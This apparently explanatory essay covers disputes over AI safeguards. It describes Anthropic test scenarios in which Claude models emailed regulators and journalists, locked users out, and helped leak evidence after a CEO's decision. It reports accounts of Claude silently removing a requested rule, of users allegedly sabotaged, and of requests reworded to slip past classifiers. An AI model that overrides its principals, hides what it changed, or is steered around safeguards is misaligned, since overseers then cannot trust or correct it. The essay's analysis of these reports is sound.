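The manual also helps explain why the switches seemed arbitrary. ChatGPT's router evaluated each message separately, but the Codex safeguard mostly applied to whole accounts. Once the system flagged an account, its owner could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex even for harmless requests. Users who studied the request that got a poor answer might therefore learn nothing about the cause. OpenAI said it planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

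Users could get the newer model back by verifying their identity through the Trusted Access program. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that the company was using "false triggers about cybersecurity" to lock people out. The subscriber on Hacker News reported that the rerouting had returned even after verification.

OpenAI started the rerouting before its products could reliably notify users. According to the manual, only the latest test version of the command-line tool showed a notice, and the other versions would follow within days. Software developers using the API were due to receive an error citing OpenAI's cybersecurity policy if the company suspended their access to the model. The error would interrupt their work, but they would know that the new model had not answered their request.

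The notices became more informative. For GPT-5.6, a later model, OpenAI's help page describes a message telling users that their request needs additional safety checks, which may take time. Users can wait or retry with a faster model, which the message warns may be less capable.

Suspicion persisted. In *Three possible bugs*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber reported that choosing the expensive Pro model seemed to produce answers from GPT-5.5 mini. The subscriber wasn't sure whether other users had the problem and asked them to check.

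## Rumored safeguards that did not exist

In spring 2025, people came to believe in two safeguards that no provider had built. The rumors were that Claude reported its users to the police and that ChatGPT hid a watermark in its text. They came a few months before the first of the disputes in which ChatGPT and Codex users could show that OpenAI had switched their models.

### Claude and the police

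On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card describing its tests. In one group of tests, Anthropic placed the model in scenarios where its users were doing something egregiously wrong, gave it access to a computer's command line, and told it in the system prompt to "take initiative" or "act boldly." Under these conditions, Opus 4 frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement.

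In the system card's example, Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a simulated drug company. Its system prompt included an instruction to follow its conscience even if that conflicted with routine procedures. While answering a simple question from a simulated user, the model found plans to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial. Before the user could intervene, it emailed a summary to two government offices, copying a third and the news organization ProPublica.

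Anthropic also searched 414 test conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly requested. It found 58 cases for Opus 4 and 36 to 45 for each of three other Claude models. The counts don't measure how often Claude would email anyone under ordinary instructions, because they include much milder actions and the program running the tests could write its own system prompts. Anthropic did report similar but less extreme behavior under subtler prompts. It warned users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action, because a model with incomplete information might accuse the wrong person.

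Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, summarized the tests that day in a thread on X. In one post he warned about telling Opus to "be bold" after giving it tools that can affect the real world. In the next, he wrote that if the model thought someone was doing something "egregiously immoral," such as faking data in a drug trial, it would contact the press or regulators, try to lock the person out, or do all of these. He didn't repeat the condition from the first post in the second, which people then quoted alone.

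VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* nicknamed the behavior "ratting" mode and at first called it a "feature." The site corrected that word because Anthropic had not designed the behavior, but the article still refers later to the company's "stated policy and feature." It also quotes a co-founder of Raindrop AI, a startup that monitors AI products, who wrote that Claude would "CALL THE POLICE" if it detected "something illegal" and said he would never give the model access to his computer.

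| Version | Instruction to act boldly | Tools | What sets it off | How it is presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Included | Command line | Egregious wrongdoing | Behavior in test scenarios |
| Bowman's two posts together | Included | Real-world tools | Egregiously immoral conduct | Tendency found in an assessment |
| His second post alone | Missing | Command-line tools | Egregiously immoral conduct | Something the model will do |
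| VentureBeat's summary | "Certain circumstances" | "Enough permissions" | Wrongdoing | A "feature," until the correction |
| Raindrop co-founder's post | Missing | Missing | Anything illegal | Something the model will do |

The loss of detail resembles what Allport and Postman saw in their retelling experiments, although here most of it happened within a day and the original was one click away. The claim about the police had some basis, since the system card had mentioned emails to law enforcement. More importantly, the retellings presented a test result as a rule for customers. They also lowered the threshold from egregious wrongdoing to anything illegal, which could include copying a film.

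Some retellings included the conditions. BGR, for example, quoted both the system card and Bowman's later correction. But it also wrote that Bowman had called his post not entirely accurate. In the note BGR quoted, he said only that people were taking the post out of context.

Anthropic's spokesperson answered VentureBeat's questions by pointing to the system card. Bowman deleted the post and wrote that the behavior "isn't a new Claude feature and it's not possible in normal usage." He was right that it wasn't a new feature, but saying it wasn't possible in normal usage went too far. Bowman himself called the style of prompting "unusual but not super exotic" in his reworded post, and Anthropic had seen milder versions of the behavior with subtler prompts. Any developer could give Opus 4 an email tool and tell it to show initiative. According to VentureBeat, the new wording didn't convince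 the critics.

Some of the critics' objections didn't depend on the rumor. A co-founder of Nous Research, which develops open-source AI, asked why anyone would use such a tool when language models commonly mistakenly treat spicy mayo recipes as dangerous. Anthropic had raised the same worry about misfires. The critics wrongly believed that Anthropic had built a system for reporting users, but they were right that a model told to act boldly and given an email tool might report someone who had done nothing wrong.

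VentureBeat thought the backlash might drive users away, but it gave no figures.

### A similar test in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic published research with another whistleblowing scenario. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, worked for a fictional version of Anthropic's own safety team. Its instructions included doing "the right thing, even when it's hard."

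Atlas found conflicting results in a safety test of an upcoming model and emailed the chief executive, a simulated Dario Amodei. He replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. Atlas told him it respected the decision, then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it.

The Bureau distinguished the test from the product much more clearly than the 2025 stories had. It put the word "simulations" in the headline, described the setup and stated that no real employee had leaked anything. It also quoted Maury Shenk, head of the AI company Ordinary Wisdom, who warned that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome and that Anthropic may benefit from making AI look dangerous.

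The article is less clear about where Claude's behavior came from. Near the top it describes Claude as "programmed" to do the right thing, which sounds like a property of the product. Readers learn only later that this was an instruction written for the scenario. The most alarming phrase, "AI out of control", again came from someone who had worked on the tests, lead researcher Aengus Lynch. The Bureau also presented Amodei's role as a discovery, because Anthropic's 14,000-word post had left it out and his name appeared only in the transcripts. Anthropic could have avoided that by naming him in the post. Anthropic had not answered the Bureau's request for comment before publication.

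### Strange spaces in ChatGPT's text

The watermark rumor began in April 2025, when the company Rumi Technologies noticed an unusual character in longer texts from two new OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks* identifies it as the narrow no-break space, which looks like an ordinary space but has a different code, so software can find it easily. Rumi suggested it was a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies text as the work of a particular model.

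OpenAI told Rumi that the characters were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning," a kind of training that rewards a model for good answers, and not a deliberate watermark. Aragon Research was not fully convinced, noting that the characters appeared systematically and that OpenAI had reportedly just begun testing watermarks on images. However, a quirk learned in training would also produce a systematic pattern.

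The positions of the spaces also fit OpenAI's explanation. In *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text*, a discussion on Hacker News, one reader noted that the examples came from phrases such as "FY 2025" and "$8.7 billion." Careful typesetters put no-break spaces there so that a line doesn't end between the two parts. Another reader recalled that Tesla had used spaces in internal emails to identify leakers, so the method was at least known. But the spaces would make a poor secret watermark for a product with millions of users, because anyone could find them by searching for a single character.

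Outsiders still could not verify OpenAI's account of the training. Patrik and other users on the company's developer forum later found the same character in GPT-5's answers and treated it as a bug that made text look cramped. One of them read about the watermark story and concluded that the training data had been "contaminated" with the character. OpenAI's quoted explanation hadn't mentioned contaminated data, so the denial had changed as people passed it on.

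### The watermark OpenAI kept back

The suspicion was reasonable because OpenAI had built a text watermark. The Wall Street Journal revealed in August 2024 that the company had working prototypes but had not released them. Willison (2024) quotes the newspaper's figures from two surveys OpenAI conducted or commissioned in April 2023. In the first, people around the world supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. In the second, 69 percent of ChatGPT users believed technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations. Nearly 30 percent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't.

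The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT* repeated the 30 percent figure but left out the part about a rival. That omission suggests that these users objected to watermarks as such, when some of them may only have wanted to avoid being the ones whose text was marked. The survey measured only what people said they would do.

After the Journal's story, OpenAI updated an older post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), to confirm that it had developed a text watermark and was still considering it while researching alternatives. It said the method was highly accurate but easy for determined people to defeat, and that it might stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language. It also warned that even a low rate of false positives would produce many of them across a large volume of text. OpenAI didn't mention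 the survey.

A language model often has several equally suitable next words and normally picks one at random. A text watermark of this kind makes the choice depend on a secret key and the preceding words, so it needs no strange characters. Anyone with the key can then check whether the words in a text match it more often than expected by chance.

*Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Gruber, 2026) compares this to testing whether a coin is fair. Suppose ordinary text matches the key on 50 percent of such choices and marked text on 60 percent. After 25 choices, marked text would average 15 matches and ordinary text 12 or 13, a difference too small to show whether a text was marked. After 400 choices, the averages would be 240 and 200, and ordinary text would reach 240 only about once in 25,000 times. A detector that used 240 as its threshold would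 still wrongly flag about 400 of every 10 million essays written without AI, so the 69 percent who feared false accusations had some reason for concern.

The Independent had also reported that OpenAI's watermark was a pattern in word choice. Anyone who remembered this in April 2025 had reason to doubt that the odd spaces were the same watermark.

### Real watermarks arrive

European law led to real text watermarks in 2026. ACS's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* reports that since August 2 providers have had to make AI-generated text detectable, except for very short passages. Anthropic announced that it would mark Claude's text worldwide. On its first support page, it called the watermark "imperceptible" but didn't explain how it worked, so Gruber guessed that it used invisible characters, as Rumi had suspected of ChatGPT.

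Within days, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explained that the watermark was in the choice of words, contained no hidden characters and could not identify a user. This corrected Gruber's guess but made him angrier. He argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing and that he wanted the best word every time. Anthropic answered such concerns by citing Google DeepMind, which had developed the method and found no significant difference in how users rated marked and unmarked answers. Average ratings can't show whether one writer lost a slightly better word, and Gruber objected to the principle as much as to any loss of quality.

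Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*, reported that US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60 percent in a week and that some subscribers canceled. One free removal tool received more than 14,000 stars on GitHub, where a star is roughly a bookmark.

Much of this effort was misdirected. According to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), the tools often targeted hidden characters, which Claude's watermark doesn't use, and nobody could verify their makers' claims because Anthropic had not released its detector. Stanciuc wrote that the marking had begun on August 2, but Anthropic wrote on August 14 that future models would carry the watermark and that older ones would get it over the coming months. The Claude text that people were cleaning in mid-August therefore probably had no watermark. Some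 makers also claimed that their tools worked on OpenAI's watermarks. OpenAI was already marking images and audio by then, and ACS reported that the company had told ChatGPT users that month of a plan to expand its marking, but it did not start marking text until October.

On October 5, OpenAI updated *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) to say it was extending its marking to text in the EU. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) calls the system textGrain. Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026) reports that it applies to eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and that API developers anywhere can opt in. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), OpenAI still described text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

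The law partly removed the situation the 2023 survey asked about, because rivals in the EU now have the same duty. Anthropic has promised a default watermark everywhere, and OpenAI is the rival without one outside the EU. Anthropic said it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. If the survey was right, some Claude users can be expected to move to ChatGPT, but neither company has published figures that would show whether they have.

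### Was publishing the mistake?

The police story could discourage providers from testing their models and publishing the results. Anthropic voluntarily published a troubling finding from its own tests, which led to a false story about its product. A company that had never run such tests, or had kept the results private, would have avoided the backlash that day. If providers test or publish less as a result, outsiders will know less about what models can do.

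But saying nothing would have been risky too. Developers were already giving models email accounts and command lines, and one of them might eventually have seen Claude contact a regulator. Without the system card, that developer would have had good reason to suspect a secret reporting feature, and Anthropic would have had no earlier document to cite when denying it. Users discovered OpenAI's safety router similarly, by finding an unfamiliar model name in their own data.

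The wording seems more to blame than the decision to publish. In the system card, Anthropic put the conditions and the finding in the same sentence, so it was hard to quote one without the other. Bowman split them across two posts. The Bureau's headline, like the system card, kept them together by including the word "simulations," which anyone who shared the headline also shared.

Better wording would not have prevented every complaint. VentureBeat quoted the system card's conditions and still called the behavior a feature, and some customers would object to a model that emails regulators, whatever its instructions. But Bowman could have fit the whole finding into one post by saying that Claude reported a fraud to regulators in a simulated company, after testers gave it email and told it to act boldly. Nobody has tested whether that version would have spread as widely or stayed intact as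 it spread.

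## Claude Fable 5's invisible limits on AI research, June 2026

In 2025 people had believed in safeguards that no provider had built, but on June 9, 2026, Anthropic described a real one that users would not be able to see. It released Claude Fable 5 that day with a launch post that listed three new safeguards and a 319-page system card that listed four.

### The launch post and the system card

In its launch post, Anthropic said its new classifiers covered three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's answers). All three had a visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

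The fourth safeguard made that last statement slightly wrong. It appeared only in section 1.5 of the system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reproduces the section's original wording in full. Anthropic had limited Fable's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development," meaning work on building the most advanced language models. Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for spreading training over many chips, and chip design. Users would not see this safeguard act, and "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Fable would still write the answer, but Anthropic would have altered the prompt or the model to make the answer less useful. Such a session involved no fallback, so it looked the same as the 95 percent.

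Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. The traffic figure isn't directly comparable to the 5 percent of sessions in which the visible safeguards might act, because one session can contain many requests. The estimate was a forecast that nobody outside the company could check.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the limits. It worried about speeding up AI development in general, though it was unsure how serious that risk was. It worried more about helping other developers build models as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards." Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also affect developers willing to break the terms. The limits were much narrower than the rule they enforced, since the consumer terms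 prohibit developing any product that competes with Anthropic's services, including training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models."

People learned about the safeguard by reading the card. A Hacker News user posted a link to Anthropic's card at 4:58 p.m. on release day, and 52 minutes later another user pasted the passage into the discussion. Critics soon called the passage "buried," which is only partly fair because Section 1.5 starts on page 13 of the revised card. But the launch post, which far more people would read, gave readers no reason to look for it.

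A developer named Ready wrote an early post that spread widely. He runs a small travel app and had trained his own models to search and rank its results. He wrote that if Claude gave him bad advice about those models, he couldn't tell whether Claude was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had interfered. None of Anthropic's examples resembled a travel app, but the company hadn't said where frontier development begins. Ready also misreported 0.03 percent of traffic as 0.03 percent of developers. That mistake may have favored Anthropic, since as many as 0.1 percent of organizations could have been affected.

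### What the critics objected to

Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, which anyone can download and modify, objected in Interconnects the same day. He wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI." He accepted the visible filters and asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests as well. He suspected that the safeguard had more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety, because the company had treated this one area so differently.

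Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Someone persuaded by that argument would have less reason to accept any safeguard, including those against bioweapons.

The evidence doesn't settle Anthropic's motive, because keeping rivals away from its best model would serve both safety and business. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that the company probably had both motives and that both were legitimate. He also noticed a tension in the system card, where Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its senior researchers and had not doubled the company's pace of progress. Yet Anthropic considered the model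 too helpful to give to competitors. The two positions are compatible, since a model can save a rival months of work without replacing anyone, but suspicious readers could cite the tension as a reason to doubt Anthropic's motive.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, attacked the safety reasoning itself. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, he argued that a company wanting to slow AI down should stop using its own top model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then not advance "by definition," and the gap between the leader and the rest would shrink. Anthropic had done the opposite. Howard's proposal would work only until a competitor caught up, because that competitor would then be at the frontier and could push it forward. His complaint about unequal power doesn't depend on that step, though. (He made clear that he didn't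 want to slow AI down at all.)

The safety researchers who held back from using Fable had a more practical problem, since some of their work looks a lot like frontier development. Training a model to be safer, for example, requires much of the same machinery as training it to be more capable. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also points out that Anthropic could later widen a hidden safeguard without outsiders knowing. They might see the model get worse at some tasks, but they could not connect this to a change in policy.

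### The reversal

On June 10 Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible. It posted a longer statement at 5:56 a.m. UTC on June 11, less than two days after the release. Anthropic wrote that flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 and that users would see this every time. On the API, Anthropic would refuse flagged requests and return a reason. The company apologized for "not getting the balance right."

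Mowshowitz called the quick reversal "A+ work" but gave the explanation a B-, because he wanted Anthropic to say more about how the mistake happened. Anthropic had also added a reason for the limits. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quoted a spokesperson who said they would keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. This fits the card's example of chip design. But neither the original nor the revised version of section 1.5 mentions foreign adversaries, so people who already distrusted Anthropic could think national security was an afterthought.

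### Visibility and false positives

Anthropic warned in the same statement that the visible safeguard would flag more harmless requests than the hidden one. The reason is how a provider sets a classifier's boundary. Anthropic explained in a later post that it adds a "safety margin" around the requests it wants to stop, and made this margin larger for Fable than for earlier models. A wide margin should catch a forbidden request even after someone has reworded it to seem innocent, but it also catches some innocent requests.

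A visible boundary needs a wide margin because attackers can probe it, while a hidden one can stay close to the forbidden area. A provider could also delay the release until its visible classifier was both narrow and robust. Anthropic rejected that option for its biology safeguard and launched with a very broad classifier so that people could start using Fable sooner.

Mowshowitz argued that even a visible safeguard that triggered ten times as often would do less harm than the hidden one. In every million requests, the hidden safeguard would affect 300 and the visible one 3,000, but if people worried about hidden limits on 3 percent of their requests, they would worry about 30,000 of them. These numbers were illustrations, and nobody has measured how much people actually worry. The comparison also treats a worry and a weaker answer as similarly harmful, although someone who worries needlessly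 still gets an answer at full quality. His conclusion is more convincing for people who base important decisions on the answers, since they may have to repeat or check work that was fine.

The visible version also annoyed people, but for a different reason. Replying to Anthropic's statement, one user said that anyone who wanted an answer from Opus would ask Opus, and complained about having to stop the model, switch back to Fable and try again.

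Mowshowitz also reminded the critics that every AI company suppresses some kinds of answers in ways users can't see, mostly through training. That is true, but a limit from training is part of the model that everyone uses, so people can compare notes on what it does badly. Fable's hidden safeguard depended on a judgment about each request, so two people could both report their experience honestly and be describing different behavior without knowing it.

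### How the story changed

Anthropic used the hidden safeguard for about two days. Many reports about the reversal described something else, a secret switch to a weaker model:

- Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that when a researcher used Fable to build an AI, "the program would default to a less capable model."
- *Anthropic Reveals Hidden AI Limits After Developer Outcry*, from the technology site it-daily, described requests "quietly rerouted to a less capable model." It also called the system card an internal document, although Anthropic had published it.
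- Futurism wrote that the policy could have sabotaged people by "quietly bumping them down to less powerful models."
- A newsletter issue, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, gave a similar account, although the center specializes in AI risk.

All four contradict the original card, in which Anthropic ruled out a fallback for these requests. Only the visible safeguards, such as those for cybersecurity and biology, switched models and notified users. Goldman had described the mechanism correctly in Fortune the day before Quiroz-Gutierrez's article appeared there.

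Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* got the start of the story wrong. It reported that researchers "noted something odd" and found Fable rerouting their requests, and that the documentation didn't disclose this. In fact, researchers had learned of it from the documentation. The error makes a stated policy sound like an experimental result, because readers would think that researchers had caught Fable giving weakened answers. That would have been much stronger evidence of how often it happened.

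Anthropic's own wording may explain why so many journalists made the same mistake. The company had replaced the mechanism as well as ending the secrecy, but it told them it was changing the safeguards "to make them visible" and that flagged requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8." Anyone who read only this would naturally assume that the requests had previously been falling back invisibly.

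Anthropic had also rewritten section 1.5, so people who checked the official card after June 11 found a description of a fallback. The card's changelog mentions an earlier version but doesn't reprint it. The best surviving clue to the original safeguard is on page 250, where Anthropic says it involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities." Anthropic adds that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, which it monitored as a possible sign of distress. The version it launched caused no increase in such signs. The prototypes' failures make sense only if the safeguard changed Claude itself.

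The story that Fable secretly switched users to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic look better in one respect than the truth did. Users can open Opus 4.8 and see how good its answers are, but they had no way to sample a limited Fable. Ball and Howard both used the word "sabotage," which made Anthropic look worse than the truth did, because it suggests that Claude planted errors. Anthropic had written that Claude would "still respond helpfully," but it published no examples of limited answers, so outsiders could not judge how bad they were. In November, developers also accused Claude of sabotaging their work.

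Howard had said that the frontier would keep advancing, with Anthropic alone in front. Two accounts also changed his argument. Quiroz-Gutierrez listed him among researchers who complained that the policy would slow AI development, and it-daily wrote that he objected to slower scientific progress.

### What one poor answer could show

According to Mowshowitz, many people on X confidently claimed that the true rate must be far above 0.03 percent. Some had presumably received poor answers and blamed the safeguard. Whether that was reasonable depends mostly on the base rate, which is how likely the safeguard was to affect them in the first place.

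Suppose that 20 percent of ordinary answers are poor and that 60 percent of limited answers are. Both numbers are invented. If b is the base rate, the chance that a poor answer was a limited one is

0.6 × b / [0.6 × b + 0.2 × (1 − b)]

The table compares an average user, with Anthropic's base rate of 0.03 percent, to someone whose own base rate is 30 percent:

| | Average user | Likely target |
|---|---|---|
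| Answers | 100,000 | 100 |
| Limited answers | 30 | 30 |
| Limited answers that are poor | 18 | 18 |
| Ordinary answers that are poor | 19,994 | 14 |
| Chance that a poor answer was limited | 0.09% | 56% |

Both users see the same kind of poor answer. For the average user, the safeguard is almost certainly not involved, because ordinary failures far outnumber limited answers. The likely target has good reason to suspect the safeguard, but even when it was applied, it may not have caused the poor answer. About six of the 18 poor limited answers would have been poor anyway, so the chance that the safeguard spoiled a particular poor answer is 12 in 32, or about 38 percent.

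A base rate of 30 percent is plausible for the few organizations Anthropic had in mind. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1 percent of organizations, and they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have limited 30 percent of their requests. If they sent more than average, the share would be lower.

People who doubt Anthropic's estimate can substitute their own. If the true figure had been 3 percent, a hundred times higher, a poor answer would still have had only about an 8 percent chance of being a limited one. Repeated failures are stronger evidence, since each poor answer triples the odds. Under Anthropic's estimate, the chance that an average user was being limited would reach about 66 percent after eight poor answers in a row. But this assumes that the safeguard affected either all eight answers or none, and that the failures were otherwise unrelated, when a single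 difficult task can easily produce eight bad answers.

So a small number of people building large models had reason to be suspicious, and most others were mistaken, but users had to guess which group they were in. A company training a frontier model knew it was a likely target, and Ready could have guessed that his travel app was not. A safety researcher who trained medium-sized models had no good way to choose a number between 0.03 and 30 percent.

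### Benchmarks and lost users

The best-documented practical effects came from the other safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were evaluating Fable or Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded each switch between models in a separate log entry, not in the answer itself. A person at a screen would see a notice, but a testing program that collected only the answers would miss the switch unless someone also searched the logs.

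Most testers used the API, where they had to decide whether to let Opus 4.8 try a refused request or to count the refusal as a failure. Vals AI, a testing company, published results for both methods. Without Opus's help, Fable's overall score hardly changed, falling from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent and it dropped from second place to 94th. Both scores are valid, since the higher one measures what users get if they accept the fallback and the lower one measures what Fable itself will answer.

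Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, tried to separate Fable's results from Opus's. About 35 percent of the tasks triggered a refusal, sometimes halfway through, and Opus finished them. The pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6 percent on those Opus took over. The switch may not explain the whole gap, because the flagged tasks could also have been harder. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, let Opus take over on about 8 percent of tasks and reported one combined score.

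Anthropic had the same problem in its own tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, 20.9 percent of Fable's trials triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus. Fable scored 84.3 percent, between Opus's 82.7 and Mythos's 88.0.

These results show what happens when a provider discloses a safeguard but puts the notice where the affected people don't look. None of them measures the hidden limits, which would have left testers with no log entry to search for.

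Some organizations avoided Fable because of the requirement that Anthropic keep all traffic for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because it would have had to hand over its secret questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic admits "wrong tradeoff" after invisibly throttling rival AI researchers* reports that Microsoft restricted internal use of the model because of the same requirement. Counting either decision as a reaction to the hidden safeguard would exaggerate the safeguard's effect.

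The evidence that the safeguard itself drove people away is anecdotal. Safety researchers said they were hesitant to use Fable, and Lambert wrote that he could not trust it with his model-building work. SemiAnalysis, a company that studies the chip industry, complained that Fable was already filtering its research on running models on graphics chips. If SemiAnalysis saw refusals or notices, they came from a visible classifier, because the hidden safeguard produced neither.

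A few people described rewording their requests to get around the filters. One wrote that Fable helped with his research as long as he said "for safety reasons" every six words and never used the word "improve." Mowshowitz assumed they were mostly joking, but the jokes illustrate why Anthropic feared that people would probe a visible safeguard.

Usage figures could have shown whether many people left, but Anthropic published none for those two days. Later figures would be hard to interpret because Fable became unavailable days afterward, and Anthropic did not restore general access until July 1, after the US government lifted export controls on the model. Among the prominent critics, Ball credited the company with correcting itself quickly, according to Mowshowitz. Lambert also praised the change in a note he added to his essay on June 11, but wrote that it did "not fully address the trust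 that has been broken."

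## The claim that Claude sabotages its users' work, November 2026

On November 24, the developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that if people use Claude models for research, the models will "try to sabotage the work at every stage," and that Anthropic should be held accountable. His accusation was much broader than Fable 5's limits on AI research, which Anthropic had made visible more than five months earlier. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude sabotages AI research after viral claims* (2026) reports that the post received nearly 3 million views.

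Schirano had written only "research." Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, explained that he meant specifically machine learning research. Pearl also noted that Schirano's LinkedIn profile listed past work for Anthropic as a contract engineer. Schirano was describing his experience as a user, though his past work may have made him sound like an insider.

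### The accusations

Schirano said he was so fed up that he had built a skill, an add-on for an AI agent, called "DoNotSabotage." It sends any work meant for Claude to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini Neon. The tool shows that he was serious, but it isn't evidence of sabotage. In the passages that MadRobot and Pearl quote, he didn't identify a task that others could repeat. And because the tool sends the work to other models, he can't see how Claude would have handled it.

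On November 27, a developer who posts as Astropulse said he had been skeptical and had tested the claim on his own project, according to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026). As MadRobot describes it, he compared two image models trained on his own work, one made with Claude in 24,000 training steps and the other with Gemini Neon in 4,000. The comparison implied that Gemini had achieved more with a sixth of the training. The post drew more than 660 points on Hacker News.

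A training step is one adjustment of a model's parameters after it has processed a batch of examples, so comparing two models' step counts is of little use unless their batches are the same size. A model trained for 4,000 steps with 64 images in each batch would process 256,000 images, more than the 192,000 processed in 24,000 steps with 8 in each batch. The learning rate (how large each adjustment is) and the model's starting point can matter just as much. Even if these were all equal, Astropulse compared only one project by each assistant, and either assistant could have done unusually badly that time.

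He then had Gemini Neon audit his other projects. He said the audit found that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched," and that removing its changes made his software run models 1.6 times faster. Anyone with the code could check the speedup, but a second programmer can often speed up the first one's code, so it doesn't show that Claude slowed the software down on purpose. A fairer test would have Claude and Gemini each review code by both of them, without telling either who had written what. If each found as much "sabotage" in Gemini's code as in Claude's, the audit would not be evidence that Claude sabotaged his projects.

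Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper AI, published the most specific evidence. He wrote that Claude had "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences" in a model that predicts attraction. He also said Claude had deliberately sabotaged a model that estimates IQ. According to Pearl's description of the logs Kozloski posted, Claude seemingly agreed to add the policy on race, then removed it without reporting the removal.

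If the logs are complete, the agent secretly overrode its user, which is a serious fault whatever one thinks of the app being built. Much of the reaction was about the app. One user on X summed up the complaint as "Claude is preventing me from vibecoding a race and iq based dating app." But someone who objects to such an app can still want Claude to refuse openly.

The logs don't show why Claude did it, and they come from one company that had an interest in how people read them. They also fit poorly with the most popular explanation, that the behavior was anticompetitive, because Anthropic doesn't run a dating service that would compete with Keeper. In a Reddit thread about Schirano's post, many users reported similar experiences and, according to Pearl, broadly favored that explanation. One believed that "something engineered into the models" kept Claude from making products that could compete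 with it.

A thread about sabotage also attracts people who think they have seen it. Other commenters on Hacker News wrote that Claude and OpenAI's Codex made equally clumsy decisions once a project moved beyond well-documented areas. Their impressions are as uncontrolled as the accusers', but they do compare Claude with a competitor.

Ordinary failures are still common enough to explain many complaints. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card on a biology research exercise. Most participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2, but the model also showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment," such as citing papers that were only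 loosely relevant. A developer who found the same kind of error in machine-learning work might well suspect that the model had made it deliberately.

### Why a confession proves little

Schirano wrote that Claude would admit "it was a mistake" but not explain it. Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, objected that "asking a model doesn't prove anything," because a model will almost always apologize, even for a good choice. Breunig's quotation comes from Barlark's *Anthropic Insists Claude Is Not Sabotaging Work, Merely Enforcing Its Own Rules* (2026). Barlark is a satirical site that credits the article to a Claude model, so it is an unreliable source of exact quotations, but Breunig's argument is sound.

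Models apologize so readily partly because of how providers train them. People rate sample answers, and the provider rewards the model for giving the kind of answer people prefer, which is often one that agrees with them. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 was an extreme case of the resulting tendency to agree.

A model also can't look up its motives. It can reread the conversation, including any reasoning the software has kept, but it has no separate record of why it chose one line of code over another. When a user asks why it ruined the project, it writes a plausible answer to a question that contains the accusation. The work often has a real error in it, so an apology may be reasonable without being a confession of sabotage.

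Suppose a model apologizes in 95 percent of cases when it has sabotaged something and in 90 percent when it hasn't. (Both figures are invented.) A developer who thought there was a 10 percent chance of sabotage should then raise it after a confession to

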